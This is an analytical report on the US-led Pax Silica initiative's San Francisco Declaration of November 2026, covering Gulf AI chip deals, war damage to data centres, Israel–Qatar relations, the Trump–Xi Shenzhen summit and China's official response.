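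These rules mainly control who receives the hardware, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power through a shell company. G42 is testing a system to prevent this, called the Common Operating Picture. According to the embassy, it uses cryptography to track every workload and "token" (a small piece of text or data that a model processes) and lets American partners check in real time who is using the chips. Middle East AI News reports that at the June summit the UAE proposed a similar platform for all of Pax Silica, which would verify where American chips are and who controls them.

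Helberg has praised the system as a voluntary step. Because it is voluntary, G42 could presumably change or end it. The only detailed public description comes from the Emirati side. Cryptography can prove that a certain account ran a certain job, but someone still has to find out who owns the account. Microsoft's older $1.5 billion partnership with G42, announced in April 2024, is more binding on paper. It is subject to binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, which the two companies developed in consultation with both governments.

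### Remaining ties to Chinese companies

Al Otaiba says the UAE is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging. This is truer of AI chips than of other technology. G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments under American pressure, but Huawei helped build the UAE's 5G mobile networks, and Alibaba opened a second cloud data centre in Dubai in October 2025. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. This involved no transfer of American chips to China, but it makes it hard to say that the UAE has no AI ties to China.

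Qatar has fewer well-known AI links with China but sells it a lot of gas. Two Chinese state companies have each signed a 27-year contract for 4 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year. Vodafone Qatar chose Huawei for its 5G network.

Ports could be a harder test for the declaration, because its infrastructure category includes terminals and "hostile control". The Chinese state company COSCO runs a container terminal at Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi, and Shanghai International Port Group has run one in Haifa since 2021, despite American objections. If the signers decided that a long Chinese lease amounts to hostile control, Israel and the UAE would both have to act on their own ports, which neither has shown any sign of planning to do.

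### What the war did to energy and data centres

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf neighbours that host American forces, and the fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar was especially exposed because all its LNG tankers have to pass through the strait. The UAE can send part of its oil by pipeline to Fujairah, a port outside the strait. The closure also caused the helium shortage that affected chip plants, because Qatar's helium normally leaves by ship too.

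In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people with knowledge of the site told Reuters that the map was accurate. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran also targeted.

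State-backed companies kept building the campus after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. But six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan. They said the first phase would stay where it is, with extra protection, while the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site of about 26 square kilometres. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's details.

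Officials were considering several kinds of protection:

- underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north
- drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming
- blast-resistant concrete
- backup power and cooling

Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. Spreading out the data centres makes sense because one missile could then do less damage. But anyone checking that the chips are still where they should be would have more buildings, staff and deliveries to monitor. Dispersal could therefore make the technology harder to guard even as it protects the infrastructure, and the declaration calls on the signers to protect both.

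All of this damage fits the declaration's definition of harm to critical infrastructure, but the declaration would have done little about it. No clause obliges the other signers to defend a data centre or reopen a strait, and none gives Qatar or the UAE a say before other signers start a war that exposes the two countries to retaliation. The working group on security and resilience could still help both countries, for instance by setting standards for backup sites or for moving data abroad in an emergency.

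### Israel and Qatar on one document

On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft attacked Hamas leaders who were meeting in Doha to discuss an American ceasefire proposal. The strike missed the most senior leaders but killed six people, including a Qatari security officer. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu apologised to Qatar's prime minister later that month in a phone call from the White House. Qatar joined Pax Silica, which already included Israel, four months after the strike, and both countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026.

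Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute writes in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune that AI is achieving "what decades of diplomacy could not". In his account, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours in January 2026, after diplomats had struggled for decades to bring the two together.

Israel was a founding signatory in December 2025, as an Indian news agency report in LatestLY (2025) confirmed the day after the summit. Qatar and the UAE were the two countries that joined 48 hours apart, so the dates are wrong. Helberg visited Israel while touring the region that week, which may explain the confusion.

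Diplomacy had also achieved more than Fedasiuk suggests. Israel opened a trade office in Doha in 1996, and Qatar closed it for good in 2009, during a war in Gaza. Qatar later sent money to Gaza with Israel's approval, and the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, travelled to Doha for talks on the hostages held in Gaza. After Netanyahu's apology, the White House announced a three-way mechanism to improve communication between Israel and Qatar. American, Israeli and Qatari officials reportedly met in New York in early December 2025, days before the first Pax Silica summit. These contacts, most of which took place before Pax Silica, show that Israel and Qatar can work together directly when they need to.

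The idea that the initiative amounts to normalisation comes from the US government. Helberg said in January that Pax Silica "effectively fast-tracks diplomatic normalisation" by bringing Israel and Qatar into one framework. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, uses almost the same words, so his article is better evidence of how US officials see the initiative than of any change in relations between the two countries.

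The facts better fit the contrary reading, that Israel and Qatar each signed with Washington and not with each other. Neither text requires signers to recognise, trade with or defend each other, and both countries have belonged to the World Trade Organization since the 1990s without establishing diplomatic relations. ORF America notes that critics find Pax Silica too centred on the United States, but this may be why Qatar found it acceptable.

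Fedasiuk answers that AI is a shared megaproject, not ordinary trade, and that countries which build on American chips, cloud platforms and models will find it expensive to leave. "Once built, silicon bridges are hard to burn," he writes. But those costs would tie Israel and Qatar to American suppliers, not to each other. A data centre in Doha full of Nvidia hardware would probably already depend on networking equipment designed in Israel, but Qatar can buy that equipment from Nvidia without dealing with an Israeli company. Fedasiuk lists Qatari capital and Israeli engineering among the contributions to a common technology stack, but he does not name a project that combines them.

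The UAE is a practical example of normalisation with Israel. The two countries established diplomatic relations in 2020 under the Abraham Accords and exchanged ambassadors. Mubadala bought a stake in an Israeli gas field, and a free trade agreement took effect in 2023. Fedasiuk's claim would be much stronger if Qatar's sovereign wealth fund openly invested in Fort Foundry One.

Signing still has some political meaning. Qatar could have declined to sign alongside Israel, and the signing was public in the Arab world. Even the state news agency of Syria, which is formally at war with Israel, named Israel among the ten partners in a report by Alsaidi (2026), *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains*. If the five working groups start work, Israeli and Qatari officials may meet regularly in them, which would be a modest gain and might help in a crisis.

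### Why Saudi Arabia is absent

Saudi Arabia has the Gulf's largest economy and AI plans on the same scale as the UAE's. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Humain intends to build more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres. Helberg visited the kingdom on his January tour and said talks on its joining Pax Silica were in the "early stages". Saudi Arabia was not among the 25 members in August and did not sign in San Francisco.

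Israel may be one reason Saudi Arabia did not sign. Saudi Arabia has said it will not establish relations with Israel without a credible path to a Palestinian state, and sharing a declaration that American officials describe as normalisation could embarrass the government at home. Qatar faced the same problem and signed anyway, but Saudi Arabia has more to lose. Saudi recognition is what Israel wants most, and the Saudis would not want to appear to grant part of it without getting anything in return.

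A simpler explanation is that Saudi Arabia has had little need to join. In November 2025, before either Gulf signer had joined Pax Silica, it signed its own AI partnership with the United States, and Humain received approval for as many Nvidia processors as G42. China is also the kingdom's largest trading partner, and Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba provide cloud services there. As long as Washington negotiates chip sales with each Gulf government separately, Saudi Arabia can get much of what it wants without signing a text that might complicate its ties to China.

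## The declaration and the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen

The United States negotiates over chips with China as well as with the Gulf states. Four days after the ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, in southern China. Both were attending the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. The signing was one of several events that week that could have made the meeting harder.

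| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | Jensen Huang resigns as chief executive of Nvidia |
| 13 | American and Chinese officials discuss trade by video |
| 15 | Ten governments sign the San Francisco Declaration |
| 16 | The US Commerce Department tightens its rules on AI chips |
| 17 | China's commerce ministry objects to the chip rule, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed chips to China |
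| 18 | Trump flies from Manila to Shenzhen |
| 19 | Trump and Xi meet, and also hold three-way talks with President Vladimir Putin of Russia |
| 20 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the results on American television |

### The meetings in Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi had already met twice in 2026, and both meetings built on a trade truce they had reached in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China promised to stop retaliating against American chipmakers and to "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths. China suspended its newest controls but kept the licensing rules of April 2025, so it did less than the fact sheet described. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. Suspending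 the rule shows that the United States was willing to bargain over export controls.

In May 2026 Trump became the first US president to visit China since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They also created a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods, which presumably exclude advanced chips. Commersant reports that China would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and about Chinese limits on selling the equipment and technology to process them. Those limits matter for Pax Silica because new refineries outside China could be cheaper and quicker to build with Chinese equipment.

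AI featured more prominently in the September meeting in Washington. Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel is compatible with Trump's position because governments can warn each other about incidents without restricting any company.

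The White House also said that the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The same term appeared in the San Francisco Declaration seven weeks later. China does not seem to have adopted the term, because its official reports from Shenzhen still refer to artificial intelligence.

MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026) reports no progress on American chip restrictions or rare earths at the September meeting, and notes that the two sides had agreed before the presidents met to extend the truce by two months. Bessent said China was on course to buy the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). US officials said rare earth deliveries were also falling short.

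### What was at stake in November

The extended truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, less than eight weeks after the Shenzhen meeting. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considered the conditions for another extension the most important issue (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). He thought the leaders might negotiate up to the deadline. He also said the dispute had moved from tariffs to export controls, meaning American limits on chips and Chinese limits on rare earths.

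On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the American limits with a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil belong to China's AI organisation, WAICO. Data centre operators also need a licence to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, Ganglani reports. The department said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" on 17 November.

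The rule came during a scandal at Nvidia, the company whose chips the two governments argue about most. Huang, who had led it for 33 years, resigned on 12 November after allegations of an affair with a Chinese spy. China denied that the woman was a spy, and the evidence that she was seems weak. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2026*, a Bloomberg reporter, citing CNN, said that US intelligence did not prove she was one.

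The scandal still had political effects. Maxwell writes that it increased scrutiny of how Nvidia's technology might reach China. Three US House committees arranged to interview Huang behind closed doors on 1 December. Bessent publicly described differences between his department and Commerce over chip restrictions. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States should stop inventing spy stories as "a pretext for imposing technology restrictions" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*).

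Rare earths gave China bargaining power. Before the meeting, the United States accused China of breaking the terms of the truce and urged it to export more of the metals, according to Vinciguerra (2026), *Pax Silica. Usa e alleati firmano l'intesa per una IA protetta*. The request also covered exports to American allies, including Japan, whose supplies China had been restricting since January. The United States was therefore seeking Chinese supplies for at least one country that had just signed a declaration about depending less on such suppliers.

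On 18 November, hours before Trump landed, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation as Trump lands for the Shenzhen summit* (Stan, 2026). One risk analyst saw room for an AI security hotline between the United States and China. Trump, however, told the APEC leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

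### What the two governments reported

The presidents talked for about an hour on 19 November and were friendly in public. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In his opening remarks Trump spoke about the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme and American farmers. Xi said they should manage their differences.

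China published its account the same evening. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for more communication on trade and said both countries should address each other's concerns. He wanted them to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Much of the rest of the account concerned Taiwan, drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud. According to Xinhua, Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence".

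The White House issued fact sheets after the Beijing and Washington meetings, but there seems to be none for Shenzhen. The fullest official American account is Bessent's CNBC interview on 20 November, after he returned from the meeting. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, covers the interview in detail.

Bessent's main news was an agreement on military AI. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then spoke of "major military actions" and later of launching a "major military operation". The first wording would require a person to take part even when software picks a single target for a drone, while the last might cover only the decision to start an attack. Neither government seems to have published an agreed text, and China's account contains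 only Xi's general remark about human control. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement would be broader under any of these wordings.

Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips and that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia processor China could buy under licence. He described a "robust discussion" of trade but gave no specifics. The tariff cuts that the Board of Trade has been preparing, on about $30 billion of imports in each direction, would have to wait. The future of the truce would apparently have to wait too, though the presidents could take it up at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

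BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is more positive, reporting that the presidents agreed on basic safeguards for AI and on keeping the truce. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent confirms this. The guardrails could be a loose description of the military agreement, but both governments had little reason to hide a firm decision on the truce, since it would have been good news for them.

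The three-way meeting with Putin produced a joint declaration. The leaders reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks but remained divided over trade, Ukraine and Iran, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported nothing new on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

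### Whether the declaration came up

On 16 November, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether the declaration would affect the meeting and whether China would bring it up. Mao criticised "exclusive groupings" in AI in general terms, but said of the meeting only that "the two sides are in communication", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*. She did not say whether China would raise the declaration, which is normal for a spokesperson three days before a summit.

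There is no public evidence that anyone raised the declaration at the meeting. Neither Xinhua's account nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions Pax Silica or the San Francisco Declaration, but both are selective. Xinhua leaves out chips, even though Bessent's "very firm line" suggests that Trump may have discussed them with Xi. Governments often omit points on which they made no progress, and Xi's call to address each other's concerns could cover almost any complaint.

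The talks probably did cover supply chains more broadly. Stan reports that US officials told CNBC before the meeting that the talks would focus on carrying out the 2025 trade agreement, which includes rare earths. They also said Trump did not plan to raise the Nvidia allegations, and Bessent confirmed afterwards that the subject had not come up. He seems to have made no similar statement about Pax Silica, possibly because nobody asked him.

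### Was the signing timed for the summit?

No US official appears to have said publicly that the declaration was a signal to Beijing, though much of the press coverage mentioned the signing and the summit together, which can suggest that it was. To count as a signal, the declaration would need a message, an intended audience, and some sacrifice or risk for the sender. Without that sacrifice or risk, a government that is bluffing could make the same statement as easily as one that is serious. A government can commit resources in advance, for example by moving troops, or make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

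The declaration does not name China, but Chinese officials would easily have recognised their country in its passages on "hostile actors" and excessive dependencies.

Allies and members of Congress had at least as much reason as Beijing to pay attention to the declaration. Allies had seen Trump approve sales of the H200 to China and might have worried that he would offer Xi more in return for rare earths. A joint text signed before the meeting could have reassured them a little. Members of Congress were investigating the Nvidia affair and wanted evidence that the administration was protecting American technology. If the declaration was meant for either group, Trump had no need to mention it in Shenzhen.

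The United States gave up little by signing, because it could ignore a non-binding text without breaking any law. It ran a small risk of annoying Xi before a meeting that Trump wanted to go well. Some of the other signers took a larger risk because they depend more on trade with China. South Korea's foreign minister was in China on 13 and 14 November, and his deputy signed in San Francisco the next day. The chip rule of 16 November was a much riskier signal, since American companies could lose sales because of it and China's commerce ministry objected to it by name.

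Several facts suggest that the timing was deliberate. Helberg gave the Financial Times an interview about the declaration for publication in the week of the summit, while Washington was pressing China on rare earths. The chip rule followed within a day, although the State Department runs Pax Silica and the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, so the two may not have coordinated. The date was also somewhat unlikely to fall so close to the summit by chance. Of the roughly 80 days between the September meeting and the one planned for mid-December, only about eight fell in the four days before a meeting between the presidents, so a date picked without regard to their schedule would have landed that close about one time in ten.

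One in ten is not very rare, and other facts point to coincidence. Pax Silica's two earlier summits, in December 2025 and June 2026, each came about six weeks after a Trump–Xi meeting, so the group had no habit of gathering just before one. Helberg had been promising working groups since January, and the group's first anniversary was approaching, a natural time for founding members to meet. He also expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, after the Shenzhen summit. If he mainly wanted to impress Xi, it would have made sense to get the Dutch and German signatures first, because of those countries' role in lithography. But he may have gone ahead without them so that the declaration would come before the summit.

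Accounts of the signing do not give the date Helberg began planning the retreat. If he began in October, after the September meeting had failed to settle the disputes over chips and rare earths, the case that the timing was a signal would be stronger. An earlier start would weaken that case less than it might seem, because an organiser could have chosen the weekend before the summit many months in advance. China had announced in 2025 that Shenzhen would host APEC in November 2026, and by May the Lowy Institute expected Trump and Xi to meet there.

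US officials probably knew about the summit and were content with the timing, or at least saw no reason to avoid it. The evidence doesn't establish that they designed the declaration as a warning to Xi. If it was a warning, it had little visible effect. Xi went to the airport in person three days after the signing, and neither government reported any change in China's position on rare earths or chips.

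### Guarding technology with allies while selling chips to China

The Trump administration asked nine partners to keep sensitive technology from hostile actors while also licensing the sale of powerful AI processors to China. Bessent explained this by saying that the United States does not want to separate its economy from China's. "We just need to de-risk," he said. In practice, this means selling China ordinary goods and second-tier chips while withholding the best processors and finding other suppliers for whatever China could cut off.

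The two policies can be compatible if China can buy less advanced American chips but not the best ones. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The rule on overseas data centres helps because a ban on selling the newest chips achieves little if Chinese companies can rent them in Malaysia. Supporters of the sales also argue that Chinese companies that buy American chips have less reason to develop their own.

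That last argument looked weaker by November. Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was building its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. His description fits November better than the months before it, when Nvidia was still making large sales to China under licence. If China no longer wants the H200, permission to buy it gives American negotiators less leverage.

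Rare earths offer another way to reconcile the two policies. The signers want new mines, refineries and magnet factories, which take years to build, and they need Chinese supplies in the meantime. On this view, the truce gives Pax Silica time to build them. A senior US official argued in July that reducing dependence on China would require a strategy for the whole supply chain, according to Seth (2026), *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths*. But the original truce lasted only a year and the September extension added two months, which makes it hard for an investor to plan a refinery.

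The other nine signers do not take part in the bargaining, which puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose Trump agreed in Miami to sell China a better processor in exchange for more rare earths. Japan might welcome the metals, but a Japanese company that had given up Chinese orders for shared security would see an American competitor gain from the deal. The declaration would not prevent this. Bessent said on 20 November that the limit on chips had not changed.

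Tariffs and farm goods are easier to bargain over. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with agriculture, where they can show results and build trust. China's commerce ministry said on the day of the summit that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The ministry called the video conference of 13 November the first meeting of the Board of Trade, although the White House had said in September that the board was already operating.

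## China's official and state media response

The Chinese foreign ministry criticised the San Francisco Declaration briefly and in general terms on 16 November, the day after the signing. A government newspaper was more critical on 24 and 25 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, accusing the United States of politicising the AI supply chain.

### The foreign ministry's answer on 16 November

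A Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the declaration in the last exchange of that day's briefing. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that there should be no ideological lines or "exclusive groupings", according to the ministry's transcript. She said all parties should work together to develop and govern the technology. She did not name the United States, Pax Silica or the declaration, and did not mention supply chains.

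This was close to a stock answer. Xinhua had reported much the same language in September, when another spokesperson answered a question about the cargo-verification project in Panama.

Chinese officials did criticize Japan and the United States before the summit. In the same briefing, Mao urged Japan, one of the ten signers, to reflect on its war crimes and remove the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China. The next day the commerce ministry objected strongly to the new American chip rule. The government seems to have considered a non-binding declaration less serious than a rule that could stop Chinese companies from renting processors.

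The state television channel CCTV News reported Mao's answer the same afternoon. Her phrase "exclusive groupings" is more dismissive in Chinese, where it reads "closed and exclusive small circles". The report also omitted the half of Bloomberg's question that asked whether China would raise the declaration with Trump, so its audience could not tell that Mao had avoided answering it.

### The commentaries in Science and Technology Daily

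Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, mainly covers research and industry. Xi sent it a congratulatory letter on its 40th anniversary in January 2026. Its commentaries must be consistent with government policy, but they carry less authority than a ministry statement or an editorial in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

The first commentary appeared in Chinese early on 24 November under Zhang Mengran's byline. Science and Technology Daily's English version, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, followed that afternoon and was credited to staff reporters. On 25 November, Zhang and Zhong Jianli condensed the argument into a few harsher sentences in a short video. In the accompanying text, Science and Technology Daily accused the signers of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". The English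 commentary does not use the word "blockading".

The timing of the commentaries is weak evidence of an instruction from higher authorities. They came five days after the Shenzhen meeting, which would fit a decision not to spoil a summit Xi was hosting, but a specialist newspaper may also take nine days to comment on a diplomatic text without any such instruction.

The argument has four steps:

1. AI depends on worldwide cooperation, because it needs open-source developers, hardware made in many countries and varied markets.
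2. Excluding China raises costs, slows innovation and deprives companies of a large market.
3. Export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers grow and weakened Nvidia in China.
4. A few governments should not decide who takes part in governing AI.

### How the paper uses its Western sources

Zhang supports these steps with four Western sources: the technology news site Shattered, the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, the Associated Press (AP) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The Chinese and English versions use them differently.

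| Source | Chinese version | English version |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered, 16 November | Buying only from allies is usually expensive and will raise supply chain costs | Relying only on US allies "could increase costs" |
| Elcano, January | Pax Silica is a non-binding statement of intent, a political signal and not a new set of policies | Pax Silica is a declaration of shared principles "still without an implementation mechanism" |
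| AP, June | An investigation shows that US controls are helping Chinese chipmakers grow | A report said that US controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow faster |
| CSIS, September | Many middle powers take part in different bodies without choosing sides, so the field is still open | Many middle powers are "joining everything" |

The Chinese version is more certain about the cost of buying from allies. It also represents Elcano's view more faithfully than the English version does. Elcano calls Pax Silica "a non-binding declaration of intent" and advises reading it as a signal, since it introduces no new semiconductor policies. The sentence that the English version puts in quotation marks does not appear in Elcano's English analysis, though it could come from another of the institute's publications. That sentence fairly describes the founding declaration, which created no bodies, but it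 fits the November text less well because the signers proposed five working groups.

Neither version mentions Elcano's argument that China's 2023 export controls on gallium and germanium showed it can also use its dominance in refining as leverage. The paper also left out Elcano's conclusion that China will probably lead in key parts of the chip supply chain within a few years, which would have helped the paper's case.

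### Does cooperation on AI have to include China?

American supporters of Pax Silica accept that AI depends on many countries. Fedasiuk wrote in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune that no country commands "the full stack of technical inputs". Elcano counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region has over 65% of the world market. The American supporters disagree with the paper about whether China has to be one of the partners. Fedasiuk's examples are Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory, Dutch lithography and Japanese chemicals, all from places that work closely with the United States.

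His list is weakest on minerals. He credits Australia and the Nordic countries with supplying them, but most rare earths still go through Chinese refineries, and Elcano expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade even if other countries build alternatives. Zhang's commentary also leaves out minerals. It describes an AI system that combines North American algorithms, East Asian manufacturing, European experience of governance and uses in emerging markets. Refined minerals would have been a much better example of why others need China, but mentioning them might have reminded readers that China restricts their export.

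Zhang also calls the industry an ecosystem "shaped by market forces" that politics cannot easily take apart. This is only partly true, because China's position in rare earths resulted from decades of industrial policy and massive state investment, according to Elcano. Since government policy helped concentrate refining in China, it can probably also move some of it elsewhere, though slowly.

The open-source part of the argument has little to do with the declaration. Published accounts of the text mention no limits on sharing code or using Chinese open-weight models, so developers in the ten countries can continue to do both.

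### What it would cost to leave China out

The United States answers the charge of exclusion by calling Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" whose purpose "is not to isolate others", in a statement quoted in Harici's *US forges Pax Silica alliance to counter China*. The San Francisco text supports this in that it does not name China or ban trade with anyone, but the claim about purpose is harder to defend. Harici concluded that the founding declaration clearly targeted China, and Science and Technology Daily could quote the Financial Times, which described the November text as a way to protect AI supply chains from China.

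There seems to be no independent estimate of the cost of buying the whole AI supply chain only from allies. The best figures are for minerals. The IEA estimates that new magnet rare earth supply would cost $60 billion over ten years, or $6 billion a year, shared among many countries and industries. For comparison, Nvidia said that a single tightening of American chip restrictions in April 2025 cost it $5.5 billion, according to DeepLearning.AI's *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. Rich countries acting together could afford to buy rare earths elsewhere.

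Supporters of diversification can describe the extra cost as insurance. The IEA estimates that production worth $6.5 trillion a year is exposed to China's suspended October 2025 controls. A cut-off that destroyed 1% of one year's output would cost $65 billion, slightly more than the ten-year cost of the new supply. The comparison is rough because the exposed industries also use restricted materials other than magnets, but it suggests that higher costs alone are not a good reason to remain dependent.

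Avoiding Chinese suppliers adds almost nothing to the cost of the most advanced AI processors, because the signers already buy them from Taiwan. Data centres also need older, simpler chips for power supplies and other equipment. The San Francisco Declaration has no rule against buying these from China. Such a rule could be expensive, because China has about half of the world's capacity for them, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

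Zhang's point about lost customers is stronger. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese companies supplying 86%, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. That would leave about $9 billion for foreign companies. They sold nearly 60% of the cards in 2025, and if they kept that share, they might earn around $40 billion in 2030. The difference of about $30 billion a year is five times the annual cost of the new rare earth supply, although this estimate treats a share of cards as a share of revenue.

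The Chinese government is responsible for some of that loss. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the United States had approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies by June 2026, but Chinese authorities had not let the companies buy them. DeepLearning.AI also reports that China banned American AI processors to promote its own. The ban was evidently incomplete, because Nvidia made large licensed sales there until the autumn.

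The paper offers no evidence that leaving China out slows innovation. Elcano describes one way it could: Nvidia uses revenue from older chips to develop the next generation, so losing Chinese customers would leave it with less to spend. The effect would be small if Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere.

### Have export controls made Chinese chipmakers stronger?

Market shares support the claim that Zhang takes from AP. Nvidia says it had 95% of China's AI chip market before the American restrictions. By 2025 its share had fallen to 55%, while Chinese companies had 41% and sold 1.65 million cards, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei sold about 812,000 of those. TrendForce, another research firm, forecast that Chinese suppliers would reach 50% in 2026, according to CSIS.

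Jensen Huang made the same argument while he was still running Nvidia. He said the restrictions had created opportunities for Huawei and Chinese start-ups, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies*. He knew the market well, but his company stood to gain if Washington relaxed the controls.

CSIS says Chinese buyers of older chips are switching to domestic suppliers because they fear new allied controls, their government is pressing them to switch, and the Chinese products have improved. China's capacity to make these chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025. Much of that growth would probably have happened without the American controls of October 2022, since the period began eight years earlier. The founding declaration's complaint about overcapacity referred to this sort of expansion.

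Chinese AI companies may still lack the chips they need even if domestic chipmakers gain a larger share of the Chinese market. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, writes in a Hudson Institute text that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. He adds that Huawei's latest processor, the Ascend 950PR, is still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Elcano's estimate of a six-to-18-month American lead therefore looks too short for hardware.

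The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* expects China's shortage to worsen because demand for computing power is growing so quickly. It calculates that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Feith and the Council both support the controls, but the engineering news site Electronics360 also reports that China's advanced production remains constrained, in *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026). Chinese manufacturers still cannot buy ASML's best lithography machines, and the article does not expect that to change soon.

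The controls have therefore given Chinese chipmakers more customers but left Chinese AI developers short of powerful processors. Zhang mentions only the first effect. Whether the trade-off benefits the United States depends on how long the shortage lasts. If Huawei catches up within a few years, the controls will have caused a short delay and created a permanent competitor. If it takes a decade, American companies will have had time to build a lead that may be hard to reverse.

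This evidence is about American and allied export controls, which existed long before November 2026. It would count against the San Francisco Declaration only if the signers used the declaration to introduce new controls.

### Should a few governments set the rules?

The English version says that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". The CSIS study it cites, on middle powers that join several bodies at once, suggests that few countries have lost the chance to take part. The San Francisco Declaration also does not set worldwide rules for AI.

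The complaint is stronger against the wider American system. Elcano distinguishes between "allies", which help build the technology and would come first in a crisis, and "clients", which can buy it on terms Washington sets. Malaysia and Indonesia had no say in the chip rule of 16 November, but companies there now need American licences. Countries outside Pax Silica have reason to worry that the ten signers' definitions will shape similar decisions in future.

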